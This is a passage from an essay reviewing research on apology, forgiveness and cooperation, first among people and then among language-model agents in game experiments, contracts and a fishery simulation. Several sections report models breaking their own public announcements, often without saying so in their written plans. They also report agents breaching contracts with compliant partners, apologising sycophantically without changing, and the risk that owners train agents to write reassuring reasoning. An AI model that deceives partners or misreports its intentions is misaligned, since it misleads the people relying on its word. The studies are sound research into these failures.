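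Philpot and Hornsey (2011), in *Memory for intergroup apologies and its relationship with forgiveness*, found that people's memories of collective apologies are fluid, which is another problem for surveys. They suggest that remembering an apology may not cause forgiveness. For example, people who have already forgiven might be more likely to recall an apology.

Sagherian-Dickey and colleagues asked 1,011 people about real apologies for three massacres by government forces. In El Salvador, soldiers murdered over 1,000 villagers at El Mozote in 1981. On the South Korean island of Jeju, government forces killed 25,000 to 30,000 civilians in response to armed uprisings between 1947 and 1954. On Bloody Sunday in 1972, British soldiers shot demonstrators in Derry, killing 14. The researchers surveyed the affected communities and people elsewhere in each country (in England, for the British case).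 The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Important gesture | Sincere and satisfactory | Helps healing and reconciliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Mozote area | 3.98 | 3.64 | 3.14 |
| Elsewhere in El Salvador | 3.25 | 2.39 | 2.34 |
| Jeju | 3.65 | 3.46 | 3.41 |
| Elsewhere in South Korea | 3.50 | 3.17 | 3.03 |
| Derry | 3.88 | 2.36 | 2.33 |
| England | 3.22 | 2.65 | 2.21 |

People in Derry considered the apology important but doubted that it was sincere or did much good. An apology can evidently matter to victims as an official admission after years of denial even if they don't think it heals anything.

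Trust accounts for much of the variation. People in Derry rated their trust in the British government, army, police and courts at 1.52 on average, compared with 2.61 in England. Once Sagherian-Dickey and colleagues adjusted for trust in these institutions and in the prime minister who apologised, the difference in perceived sincerity between Derry and England disappeared. In El Salvador, the victims' community trusted the president who apologised more than other Salvadorans did. He came from the party that had fought the army in the civil war, so he was apologising for his former enemies, whereas in the models the wrongdoer makes the sacrifice.

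These results suggest that an apology works best where some trust already exists, which limits its use for creating trust. But the causal direction is uncertain, because the apology in El Salvador may have raised trust. The survey took place once, seven to sixteen years after the apologies, and included no comparable community that had not received an apology. Sagherian-Dickey and colleagues also cite a study of Canada's apology for a discriminatory tax on Chinese immigrants. At first, people who found that apology sincere expected it to improve relations between the groups, but this association disappeared over time.

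### Winning over bystanders

Apologies have a much clearer effect on third parties. In two survey experiments with about 7,800 people in the United States, Mattes and Weeks described an imaginary future in which the war in Ukraine has ended and a new Russian president either apologises for the invasion or doesn't. In the first experiment, 23.6% of participants viewed a still undemocratic Russia favourably if he did not apologise, and 67.1% if he did. Support for more cooperation with Russia rose from 14.5% to 29.9%.

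Part of the effect came from the wording, since participants in the first experiment read that the president "does not apologize". In the second experiment, some participants read only that he made no comment on the war. An apology still raised favourable views by 23 percentage points compared with that version, which is a large effect for a few sentences.

Even if Ukraine rejected an apology from Russia, 61.2% of Americans viewed Russia favourably, provided the Russian public approved of the apology. An apology can therefore improve a country's reputation without reconciling it with its victims, so international praise is poor evidence that the apology has repaired relations between them. An apology can also divide the group that makes it. *The Impact of Political Apologies on Public Opinion* (2021) finds that leaders who apologise have to weigh support abroad against the risk of a backlash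 at home.

### When loyalty comes with hostility

A cohesive group may be unpleasant for outsiders. Choi and Bowles call hostility towards outsiders "parochialism", and its combination with sacrifice for fellow members "parochial altruism". Altruism and parochialism both look like traits that natural selection should remove. In their model, an altruist gives up 0.01 and gets back less than 0.001 from its own contribution, while a parochial individual forgoes the benefits of trade and mutual aid with neighbours, worth up to 0.026 when the neighbouring group is fully tolerant.

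Choi and Bowles simulated 20 groups of 26 adults, with settings meant to resemble human life more than about 7,000 years ago. Each individual inherits whether it tends to be altruistic and whether it tends to be parochial. Only parochial altruists fight. In each generation, every group meets another. The more parochial members the two groups have, the more likely the meeting is to be hostile.

A hostile meeting is more likely to become a war when one side has many more fighters, because evenly matched groups avoid fighting. Suppose fighters make up 40% of one group and 20% of another. War breaks out in 20% of their hostile meetings. The stronger group wins 60% of these wars, and the rest end in a draw. About 14% of the fighters on both sides die, and if the weaker group loses, half of its survivors die too. Descendants of the winners fill the vacant places.

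Parochial altruists do worse than others in their group, but groups with many of them win wars and expand. In the simulations, neither trait could become common without the other. Altruism made parochial people willing to risk their lives, and parochialism started the wars in which altruistic groups replaced others. The model includes group survival, which most cooperation experiments leave out, but its groups survive by having more fighters. Members don't choose to stay, and a quarter of them move to another group at random in every generation.

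The simulated population spent most of its time in either a warlike or a peaceful condition. In the warlike one, two thirds were parochial altruists, three quarters of meetings between groups were hostile, and 3.6% of the population died in war each generation. In the peaceful one, only 4% were parochial altruists and 24% of meetings were hostile. The population occasionally switched between the two, sometimes in fewer than 200 generations.

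The peaceful population had few altruists of any kind, but the model leaves out most of the ways tolerant people could sustain generosity. It has no reputations, contracts, apologies or repeated dealings between partners, and Choi and Bowles describe its assumptions as quite unfavourable to altruism. Adding any of these mechanisms might allow tolerant altruists to thrive without war, so we cannot conclude from the model that people have to choose between being generous and being peaceful.

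The model also doesn't show that people are born hostile to outsiders. Choi and Bowles say there is no evidence that the genes in their model exist, and that they have shown only how a warlike predisposition could have evolved if there is one. They cite ample evidence that teaching, chance exposure and other kinds of socialisation can redirect or override parochialism. Even in the model, war becomes less common when more people move between groups, and peace can last a long time because tolerant groups gain from dealing with each other.

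Preferring one's own group doesn't require harming anyone else, either. The friends with the boat can lend each other money and refuse a stranger without wishing the stranger harm. In Papua New Guinea, people gave more to their own language group, which is favouritism, and punished outsiders more harshly for the same offence, which is closer to hostility. A questionnaire about loyalty might not distinguish the two, so a study of cohesion should also record how members treat outsiders when being fair to them wouldn't disadvantage the group.

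## Experiments with artificial agents

Researchers can also test the moral components by having artificial agents play the same games as people and simulated players. Most recent experiments use language models, programs trained on large amounts of human writing to continue a text. The experimenter describes the game in words, asks the model for a move or a message, and includes the result in the next prompt. Because the models learned from human writing, an apology from one is no evidence that apology would arise without people. The experiments can still show, for instance, whether an announced intention predicts a model's next move.

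### Contracts and announcements

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of getting selfish agents to cooperate. The researchers told six language models to maximise their own points and matched them in every combination in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. They reported payoffs on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everybody defects and 1 is the payoff when everybody cooperates.

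| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| A single round with nothing added | 0.07 |
| New partners each round, with records of their past play | 0.23 to 0.32 |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 0.59 |
| A mediator that moves for every player who delegates to it | 0.70 |
| A contract with payments between players | 0.80 |

In the single round, the newer models almost always defected. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

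The agents proposed the contracts themselves and voted on them. In the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets nothing. If a contract makes a lone defector pay the other player 1.5, both end with 1.5, so cooperating earns half a point more than defecting whatever the other player does. Compensation works the same way in the commitment models, and the experiment shares their main simplification, because the software collects the payment and no court is needed.

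Contracts helped some models more than others. When it answered without reasoning first, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everybody had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes overly nice.

The reputation results are discouraging for intention recognition. In the mathematical models, a partner's past moves show how cooperative it is. The language models also had their partners' past moves, yet they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. When Tewolde and colleagues added information about whom those partners had played before, the average score fell from 0.32 to 0.23.

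Players face no penalty for breaking an announcement that no contract enforces. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told nine models which move they had publicly announced and what the other players had announced, then asked for their actual move. The models departed from their announced move in 56.6% of cases. The rate ranged from 29% for Qwen3-30B, a small model from Alibaba, to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash.

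Some of these departures hurt nobody. In one game, if at least one player volunteers, volunteers get nothing and everyone else gets $1. If nobody volunteers, everyone loses $5. If two of three players have announced that they will volunteer, one of them can withdraw and gain $1 at no loss to the others. Models broke their announcements 73% of the time when they could gain without harming the group, compared with 38% when the gain came at the group's expense. Most of their written reasoning did not acknowledge that they were breaking an announcement, so Shi and colleagues think the models were mostly picking the best-paying move without much regard to what they had announced.

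I don't think we can learn much about promises from this experiment. The experimenters wrote the announcements and told the models to maximise their payout, so a model that ignored its announcement was following instructions. Shi and colleagues argue that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably break its own too. But in the trust game, people usually kept promises they had written themselves, while ready-made ones had little effect.

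In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five copies of a model played ten rounds of a game together. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made its own public announcement, saw the others' announcements and then moved. Claude Opus 4.6 kept all 1,000 of its announcements in a game where the lowest effort determines everybody's reward, but broke 62% of them in a volunteering game. GPT-5.2 broke between 15% and 97% depending on the game, and Llama-4-Maverick between 10% and 99%. Evidently, models don't reliably keep their announcements even when they write them themselves. In the games with the most broken announcements, more than 90% of the breaks already appeared in the private plan, although a plan is also generated text and may not reflect how the model reaches its decision.

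A game about a shared restaurant bill shows that the rate of broken announcements is a poor measure of cooperation. Five diners split the bill equally. The expensive dish is worth 10 and costs 8, and the cheap dish is worth 5 and costs 2. Each diner gains 3 if all five order the cheap dish and 2 if all five order the expensive one. But each is tempted to switch to the expensive dish, because it is worth 5 more and adds only 1.2 to their own share of the bill.

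The GPT-5.2 agents broke 97% of their announcements, ordered the expensive dish every time and earned 2. The Llama agents broke 98% of theirs and earned 2.99, because they announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. They cooperated almost perfectly, but anyone who believed their announcements would have expected them not to cooperate. A partner who had learned this pattern could still have predicted their orders by assuming the opposite of what they announced.

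Some models became more reliable with experience. Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first dinner, 6% in the second and between 12% and 28% after that. But in groups that mixed different models, some treated announcements as binding and others treated them as empty talk, and the resulting gaps in earnings lasted from the first round through the tenth.

Messages can also change behaviour without working as promises. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) let four small models exchange one non-binding sentence before each round of four repeated games. Agents switched moves between rounds 64% of the time without messages and 19% with them. Mutual cooperation rose by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game.

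Most of that drop came from two models that had behaved oddly without messages. Qwen 2.5 switched moves 94% of the time and Granite 3.3 92%, often in step with an identical partner. For the other two models, messages reduced switching by only 15 and 8 percentage points. Lorè and colleagues measured whether agents repeated their moves, not whether they did what they had said they would.

An artificial agent may also promise something it can't do. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies promises that depend on a tool or a memory that the agent lacks, such as a chatbot's offer to send a reminder tomorrow when it can't send messages. A penalty might discourage such promises, but it couldn't make the agent keep them. This problem doesn't arise in the commitment models, because their players are always able to cooperate.

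### Who apologises, and for what

*From Apology to Action*, a November 2026 study by Grace Ufeoshi, The Anh Han and colleagues, tests apology in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Mistral Large 3. Each model played only against a copy of itself. The experimenters told the agents how the first round of their prisoner's dilemma had ended (both cooperated, both defected, or one exploited the other) instead of having them play it.

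Each agent then decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words and chose a reason from a list. After seeing each other's messages and reasons, both agents chose their next move. Payoffs were penalties. In the conventional version, each agent lost 2 points if both cooperated and 6 if both defected, while a lone defector lost nothing and the other agent lost 10. Two other versions used different penalties for mutual cooperation or mutual defection.

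The study contains 8,640 records of such pairs. In 480 of them, apologies were free and the agents knew only how the last round had ended. In 7,680, they also read about an earlier round and who had apologised after it. In the remaining 480, an apologising agent could offer compensation. Each combination of conditions had ten repetitions.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had defected, whether or not the other agent had also defected, and rarely apologised otherwise. The other two models often apologised when they weren't at fault. The table covers the records with an earlier round and compares agents that had exploited their partner with agents whose partner had exploited them.

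| | How much more often the exploiter apologised than the victim |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +97 points |
| GPT-5.5 | +95 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +14 points |
| Mistral Large 3 | −11 points |

Mistral apologised more often as the victim. When it had no information about an earlier round, it apologised all 30 times its partner exploited it, and each time both agents defected in the next round.

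Claude sometimes apologised after mutual cooperation, but only in the version of the game where cooperating agents still lost 5 points each. Such an apology might express regret about the bad outcome without admitting blame, as Maddux and colleagues say Japanese apologies often do. The study can't confirm this, because the reasons models picked from the list may not have produced their choices.

Some of the misplaced apologies look like confusion over the option labels. The prompts called defection "Option A" and cooperation "Option B", and Claude sometimes proposed that both agents cooperate by choosing A. In the compensation experiment, Claude apologised 13 times after it had cooperated, and mutual defection followed each time. In all 30 trials as the victim, Mistral similarly apologised, spoke of rebuilding trust, recommended that both choose A, and then chose A itself. An agent that mixes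 up the labels can follow its own proposal to cooperate and still defect. Repeating the experiment with the labels swapped would show how much of the gap between words and actions comes from this confusion.

Claude's apologies also depended on whether its partner had apologised before. After exploiting its partner, Claude apologised in about 70% of cases if both agents had apologised in the earlier round, but in only 23% if Claude alone had apologised. After mutual defection, the figures were 98% and 42%. This resembles the mathematical models' responsive guilt, which depends on how the partner behaves. GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised for their defections regardless of what the partner had done, which is closer to blind guilt. The resemblance is only in the pattern of apologies, because nothing in the experiment reduces an agent's payoff for feeling guilty.

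### What the agents did next

After an agent exploited its partner and apologised without compensation, what happened next depended on the agent's model, as the next table shows.

| | Apologiser cooperated next | Partner cooperated next |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

When Claude did not apologise in this situation, it cooperated only 41% of the time, so its apology was a useful sign. An apology from Mistral could be a bad sign, since after mutual defection it cooperated in 49% of cases if it had apologised and in 94% if it hadn't. GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised so regularly after defecting that there are almost no cases without an apology for comparison.

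The agents' stated reasons were no better at predicting whether cooperation would follow. When agents that had exploited their partner chose "repair trust" as their reason, mutual cooperation followed in about 74% of cases for Claude and 23% for Mistral.

In the compensation experiment, an apologising agent could take on some of its partner's penalty points. No agent did so after cooperating. The table covers the 30 trials per model in which an agent had exploited its partner. The counts to the right of the average offer column refer to the trials with compensation.

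| | Offered compensation | Average offer | Offender cooperated next | Victim cooperated next | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 points | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 points | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 points | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 points | 18 | 1 | 1 |

The Gemini trials provide the best evidence that compensation can persuade a victim to cooperate. The offenders cooperated in the next round in all 30 trials, whether or not they had paid. The victims cooperated in all 8 trials with compensation, but in only 4 of the 22 without it. But Gemini decided when to pay, so another feature of those 8 trials, such as the penalties or the wording of the message, might explain both the payment and the victim's response. The experimenters would have to assign compensation at random to rule this out.

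Only one GPT-5.5 trial lacked compensation, so there is no real comparison for the other 29, which were all followed by mutual cooperation. For Claude, mutual cooperation was more common after apologies without compensation (9 of 16) than after those with it (3 of 14), but that difference could be due to chance.

Mistral's offenders paid every time, and in 17 of the 30 trials they then cooperated while the victim defected. In effect, the victim retaliated and the offender accepted it. Han, Pereira and colleagues wanted explicit apologies to make this unnecessary. Each trial ended after one move, so nobody knows whether a Mistral pair would have settled into cooperation afterwards.

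The compensation also had no real consequences, because although the agents saw the adjusted penalties before their next move, the penalties did not count towards anything. An agent that cheated could therefore offer five points at no loss, so the results neither support nor undermine the sincerity threshold of Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues.

The experiments paired identical models, so they also don't show how an apology would work on a different model. A GPT-5.5 victim may respond well to a GPT-5.5 apology because both had the same training. Since groups of different models disagreed about what an announcement meant, they might also disagree about apologies. Ufeoshi and colleagues propose testing mixed pairs and longer games next.

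### Sharing a lake

Cooperation in a larger group requires agents to anticipate the combined effect of everyone's choices. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a language model share a resource, such as a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents catch fish and then talk, and the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. The agents can therefore take 10 tons each from a full lake every month indefinitely, because the 50 tons left grow back to 100. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses.

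Most of the models of that time emptied the lake quickly, many of them in the first month. The best, GPT-4o, lasted the full 12 months in 53.3% of runs. Letting the agents talk reduced overfishing by 21%. When the experimenters added a selfish newcomer to a group of four GPT-4o agents that had already had three months to agree on limits, survival fell to 33.3%. With three scenarios and five runs of each, this is a drop from 8 of 15 runs to 5, which is suggestive at best.

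Piatti and colleagues also tried a prompt based on universalisation, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same, and the resource lasted significantly longer. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) gives the wording, which tells each agent that the resource will shrink if everyone takes more than a stated sustainable amount. The agents therefore don't have to calculate that amount. Piatti and colleagues attribute most failures to an inability to work out long-term effects, so the agents may have needed help with the calculation more than with the morality. A prompt that asked "what if everyone did this?" without supplying the number would separate the effect of the moral question from that of the calculation.

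Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), studied whether cooperation builds up over generations. Their agents could give resources to one another, and later generations could learn from the strategies of the most successful earlier agents. Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better than those of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did better than those of GPT-4o. Only the Claude populations did even better when agents could spend some of their own resources to punish each other. The experiment closely parallels evolutionary game theory, except that the agents wrote their strategies in words and the experimenters didn't have to list them in advance. All three models are now old, so the ranking is weak evidence about newer ones.

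In 2026, Tewolde and colleagues ran a similar test of selection with newer models. When models that earned more became more common, average scores rose to 0.99 or above under repetition, mediation and contracts. Without these arrangements, the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02, as selection drove out the few agents that cooperated.

In GovSim, agents could only talk about limits. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. The software then enforced the laws. A law could cap catches, fine offenders, share out savings or expel a member. Rehm used eight models and ran each condition 40 times.

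With plenty of fish, self-government raised the number of groups that survived without anyone starving from 21 to 30 out of 40, but this difference is no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Under the harshest conditions, self-government hardly helped, and only one of the 40 groups succeeded. In those conditions, the lake could eventually supply 28 units per round, enough to feed four of the five agents at 7 units each.

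The groups often considered expelling a member but rarely did. Laws naming a member to expel made up 17% of proposals, but only 1.6% of those laws passed. Rehm then showed voters one fixed expulsion law in different forms. It passed 8% of the time when the preview named the victim. When the expulsion would happen in a later round, it passed 55% of the time, even though most voters could describe the expulsion in their own words.

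Under the harshest conditions, two changes each raised survival to 11 of 40 groups. One gave agents more opportunity to reason before they proposed laws and voted, and all 11 successful groups reduced their membership. The other started groups with 100 units in a shared treasury, and 10 of the 11 successful groups kept all five members. The two results are equal on the main survival measure, which counts starvation but not expulsion. They are opposites for group cohesion, because the first set of groups lost members while the second usually used shared funds to keep everyone.

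The agents' loyalty was also easy to change. Approval of a law that would remove the voter itself ranged from 2.5% to 91%, depending on which single note Rehm appended to the ballot. A person's willingness to sacrifice for a group can also depend on how someone asks, but a disposition that one sentence can reverse is weak evidence of attachment to the group.

### Training with moral rewards

All these experiments used models as their developers had released them. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2025), Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi instead trained a language model to make moral choices in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many choices and a program adjusts it so that highly rewarded choices become more likely.

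The experiments compared rewards based on two moral theories. The utilitarian reward is the total payoff of both players. With the payoffs from the first section, that total is 2 if both cooperate, 1 if one does and 0 if neither does, so cooperating adds 1 to the reward whatever the partner does. The deontological reward, which represents a theory based on duties, subtracts points when the agent defects against a partner who cooperated in the previous round. It has no penalty for defecting against a partner who defected. The utilitarian agent is therefore easier to exploit, since it gains a point by cooperating even with a partner who always defects.

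Tennant and colleagues report that such training could make a model abandon a selfish strategy it had learned earlier, and that some of the moral strategies carried over to other simple games. This supports the claim that cooperative conduct doesn't depend on a human body, but not the claim that engineers can do without doctrine, since they have to choose a moral theory before training and the two theories produce different agents.

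Tewolde and colleagues object that training of this kind works only if developers or users choose to apply it. A company could gain by deploying a selfish agent among cooperative ones, as a free-rider gains in a public goods game. In their own study, selection eliminated the more cooperative agents when no contract or other arrangement protected them. Moral training and enforceable agreements may therefore work better together than either does alone, though none of these studies tested the combination.

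Neither reward covers what an agent should do after a wrong, but a system proposed by Hadassah Harland and colleagues in 2023 does. According to the summary in *From Apology to Action*, their agent acts, assesses whether its behaviour was undesirable, apologises, and adapts its later actions to the user's preferences. For example, if a cleaning robot of this type kept waking the baby by taking the shortest route, it would have to recognise the noise as the problem, say so, and take the longer route. Unlike the honest apologiser in the mathematical models, this robot did what it meant to do, so it has to change what it aims for.

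### How people receive a machine's apology

A machine's apology can change how the machine behaves without having the intended effect on the person who receives it. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on apologies by AI systems, mostly from 2020 to 2023. Much of this research assumes that people apply the same social habits to computers as to each other. If so, findings about human apologies should also apply to apologies by AI systems, at least as a starting point.

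Early results were mixed. Several studies found that an apology helped restore trust in a robot. In one, the apology made the robot likeable again but did less to restore people's opinion of its intelligence. This is sensible, because an apology confirms a mistake without showing that the robot can avoid the next one. Taenyun Kim and Hayeon Song found in 2021 that the effect depended on how the agent presented the apology and whom it blamed.

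Harland and colleagues divide an apology into twelve parts, while Olshtain and Blum-Kulka identified five. One addition is "moral admission", the recognition that the behaviour was morally wrong. In their example, a waiter distracted by his phone spills coffee over a customer's book. He accepts responsibility if he says he was careless, but he also names the standard he failed to meet if he says "It was irresponsible of me to be distracted while working". The modelled apologies leave out this moral admission, which the flatmates arguing over a shared fridge needed.

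A moral admission might have less effect, or even backfire, when it comes from a machine. Customers may think that software can't be irresponsible, or may see the admission as the company's attempt to shift blame onto its product. The experiments with language models can't show whether this happens, because none varied the wording of an apology and the recipients were also models. A direct test would give people the same explanation and repair, include the moral admission for only some of them, and tell half of each group that a person had written the message.

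In a 2026 study, Turel and Cui compared how apologies by AI systems and by people affected reliance. Reliance is a better measure than a rating of sincerity because it shows what people do. But more reliance isn't always an improvement. Harland and colleagues warn that too much trust in a machine puts its users at risk, while too little leads them to reject a useful one. For example, a navigation system's apology for a wrong turn leaves the user worse off if it stops them from checking the map and the system then repeats the mistake.

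Language models are prone to this failure. Ufeoshi and colleagues cite research on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in which models apologised or reversed their position to satisfy a user without otherwise changing. Uber's riders became less forgiving after repeated apologies, but they could see when a trip was late. People who ask a chatbot for facts they don't know may not notice that it has repeated an error, so they may keep accepting its apologies for much longer.

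## What an artificial agent would need

In the mathematical models, each component works only under certain conditions. Someone must collect the penalty for a broken agreement, people who apologise must give something up, and players must know who wronged them. Pereira acknowledges the need for enforcement when he writes that contracts promote cooperation if they can be "sufficiently enforced". The modellers write these conditions into the game, but an engineer has to find a way to meet them in real software.

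### Penalties for breaking a commitment

One approach is to let agents change each other's rewards by agreement. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, trained agents in a game where apples grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river. Eating apples earns a reward and cleaning earns nothing, so selfish agents leave the river dirty. A contract lets one agent offer another part of its reward for each piece of rubbish the other removes. If the other accepts, the software makes the transfers automatically. Neither agent can break the contract, because the transfers are now part of the reward each is trying to maximise.

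Christoffersen and colleagues prove that selfish, rational agents will then reach the highest possible total reward if the range of available contracts is wide enough. The proof assumes that a contract can identify who deviated and that only one agent makes offers. The second assumption matters because in the version that Tewolde and colleagues tested, where every player proposes contracts and votes on them, rational players can still reject every contract and defect.

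The total payoff can also be high when the split is unfair. Suppose two players each lose 2 if both defect and 1 if both cooperate. The proposer can demand a fee of just under 1 for agreeing to a contract that makes both cooperate. The other player then ends barely above the −2 they would get without a contract, while the proposer ends near 0.

These contracts work because the training software controls both agents' rewards. A company can't change what a competitor's agent maximises. It can take money from the competitor, but that affects the agent's choices only if the competitor built the agent to give weight to money.

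Without enforcement, current agents are unreliable partners. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol as customers and suppliers in an 11-week catering contract, and told each model to maximise its own payoff. Depending on the model and role, the agents broke contracts with compliant partners in 16% to 90% of games. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the last payment once it had received all the food. The rates fell to between 2.8% and 13.1% when the prompt forbade agents to break the contract first or described incentives such as repeated dealings. But agents with these prompts often earned less, so an owner has a reason not to use such prompts.

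A deposit held by a third party removes the need to trust the agent or its owner. Both sides pay in before they start, and the third party releases the money when they have done what they promised. Because the third party already has the money, an owner can't avoid losing the deposit by deleting the agent.

The third party can make mistakes, though. Suppose breaking an agreement gains 1, and the third party confiscates the deposit D from a fraction q of cheats and a fraction e of honest players. Cheating is unprofitable if

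(q − e)D > 1.

If the third party catches half the cheats and wrongly penalises 5% of honest players, the deposit has to exceed about 2.2 to deter cheating. With a deposit of 2.5, an honest player loses 0.125 on average, an eighth of the gain from cooperating in the first section's game. If the other player receives confiscated deposits, that player also has a reason to make false accusations.

A contract can work better or worse depending on whether it is written in code or ordinary language. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents cross a board of coloured squares, using up a chip of the matching colour for each square. Each agent lacked chips of the other's colour, and on some boards neither could finish without help. On these boards, both agents finished in 61% of games without a contract, 79% when software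 turned the contract into code, and 46% when another model interpreted the original conversation. The agents promised about the same amount in both kinds of contract, but with contracts in ordinary language they made fewer of the extra trades they still needed, often because they thought the contract already covered those trades.

### Something to lose

A costly apology requires a loss, but an agent may own nothing. It or its owner could still give up at least three things.

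| | How the victim benefits | When it is almost free |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Receives compensation | The owner is rich |
| Access, such as an account on a marketplace | Is safer from a repeat | The owner can open another account |
| Computing time | Benefits only if the agent uses it to do work for the victim | The computers would otherwise be idle |

Money is the easiest sacrifice to compare with the sincerity threshold, since both sides can see whether the payment exceeds what a cheat would have gained. Losing access may hurt more, but it also affects the owner's other customers, who did nothing wrong. Wasting computing time, like cancelling the flight in Ohtsubo and Watanabe's experiment, is a sacrifice that doesn't help the victim. Wasted computing time is weaker evidence of sincerity because an outsider can't easily tell whether the owner had another use for the computers.

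In all three cases the owner bears the loss. This can still improve the agent's behaviour, because repeated losses give the owner a reason to repair or replace the agent. But if the fault lies in a model that another company developed, the owner may be able to do little except change supplier. Sajja and colleagues suggest that institutions could give incentives to either the developers or the agents themselves.

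### A lasting identity

Forgiveness and guilt depend on a record of wrongs and on knowing who committed them. Wyse and colleagues point out that people can start and end AI agents at will, so an agent may lack the stable reputation that long-term reciprocity needs.

When an agent is copied, its record of offences is split among the copies. Suppose a firm runs ten copies of an agent that feels guilty after its third offence, and each copy offends twice. Together they have committed 20 offences, but none of them feels guilty. A shared count would solve this, but it would also penalise nine copies for the fault of one. That is reasonable if the fault lies in code they all run, but less so if one copy received bad data.

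A reset returns the agent's count to zero. Its victims still have their records, but can use them only if they recognise the agent when it comes back. In the earlier example, an apology had to cost more than 1 to deter a cheat. If a new identity costs 0.2, an offender can take one instead of apologising and never pay more than 0.2. A new identity therefore has to cost more than the apology.

When an owner replaces an agent's underlying model, the agent keeps its name but may behave differently. Its past record, good or bad, is then weaker evidence of how it will behave. I think the best solution is to keep two records. One would list what the owner owes, and would be kept through every copy, reset and update. The other would describe how a particular version behaved, and people would rely on it only while that version was in use.

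### Evidence of intent

Partners can nearly always observe each other's behaviour, but it may not reveal intent. In the catering contracts, only the supplier knew how much food had spoiled or what ingredients cost, so a customer who received too few meals couldn't tell bad luck from a decision to save money. The rules also allowed no messages after signing, so the supplier couldn't explain the shortfall.

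Sajja and colleagues used a language model to help classify breaches from the agents' written reasoning. About 94% of the customers' breaches were deliberate, compared with 56% of the suppliers'. If these preliminary figures are right, a supplier who assumes every missed payment is deliberate will rarely be wrong, but a customer who assumes the same about every short delivery will be wrong almost half the time.

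Written reasoning can be more informative. In one game, a Claude Opus 5 supplier made its deliveries until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients, then wrote that losing those payments was cheaper than continuing. But the text may not reflect how the model reached its decision, a limitation that also applies to the figures above. Partners also rarely get to read this reasoning, and if they could, owners would have a reason to train agents to write reassuring things.

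Someone with access to a model's internal numbers could look for patterns that accompany deliberate breaches. They would need examples whose intent was already known, and would have to check that the same patterns appear in new situations. The contract experiments didn't try this, so they provide no error rate to compare with those of the other methods. Companies are also unlikely to give a trading partner this access, so inspection is better suited to an auditor. For ordinary trade in 2026, behaviour is the easiest evidence to get, but it is reliable only where accidents are rare or the record is long.

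### Programs that read each other

If agents could read each other's code, they wouldn't have to infer intentions from past behavior. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes the theory of games in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before choosing a move. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one. In the best-known example, both players submit CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces this program back to 1984.

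The table shows what the row player earns in a single round, with the payoffs from the first section.

| | CliqueBot | Always defects | Always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **Always defects** | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Always cooperates** | −1 | −1 | 1 |

If both players submit CliqueBot, each earns 1. A player who submits anything else makes the other program defect, and so earns at most 0. Mutual cooperation is therefore stable in a single round without any penalty, because submitting a program commits the player to what it does. It is also an equilibrium for both players to always defect, so reading code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

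CliqueBot has two faults. It exploits unconditional cooperators, as one of the intention recognisers in the models did. It is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that it would defect against a program that differed from it only by an extra comment in the code.

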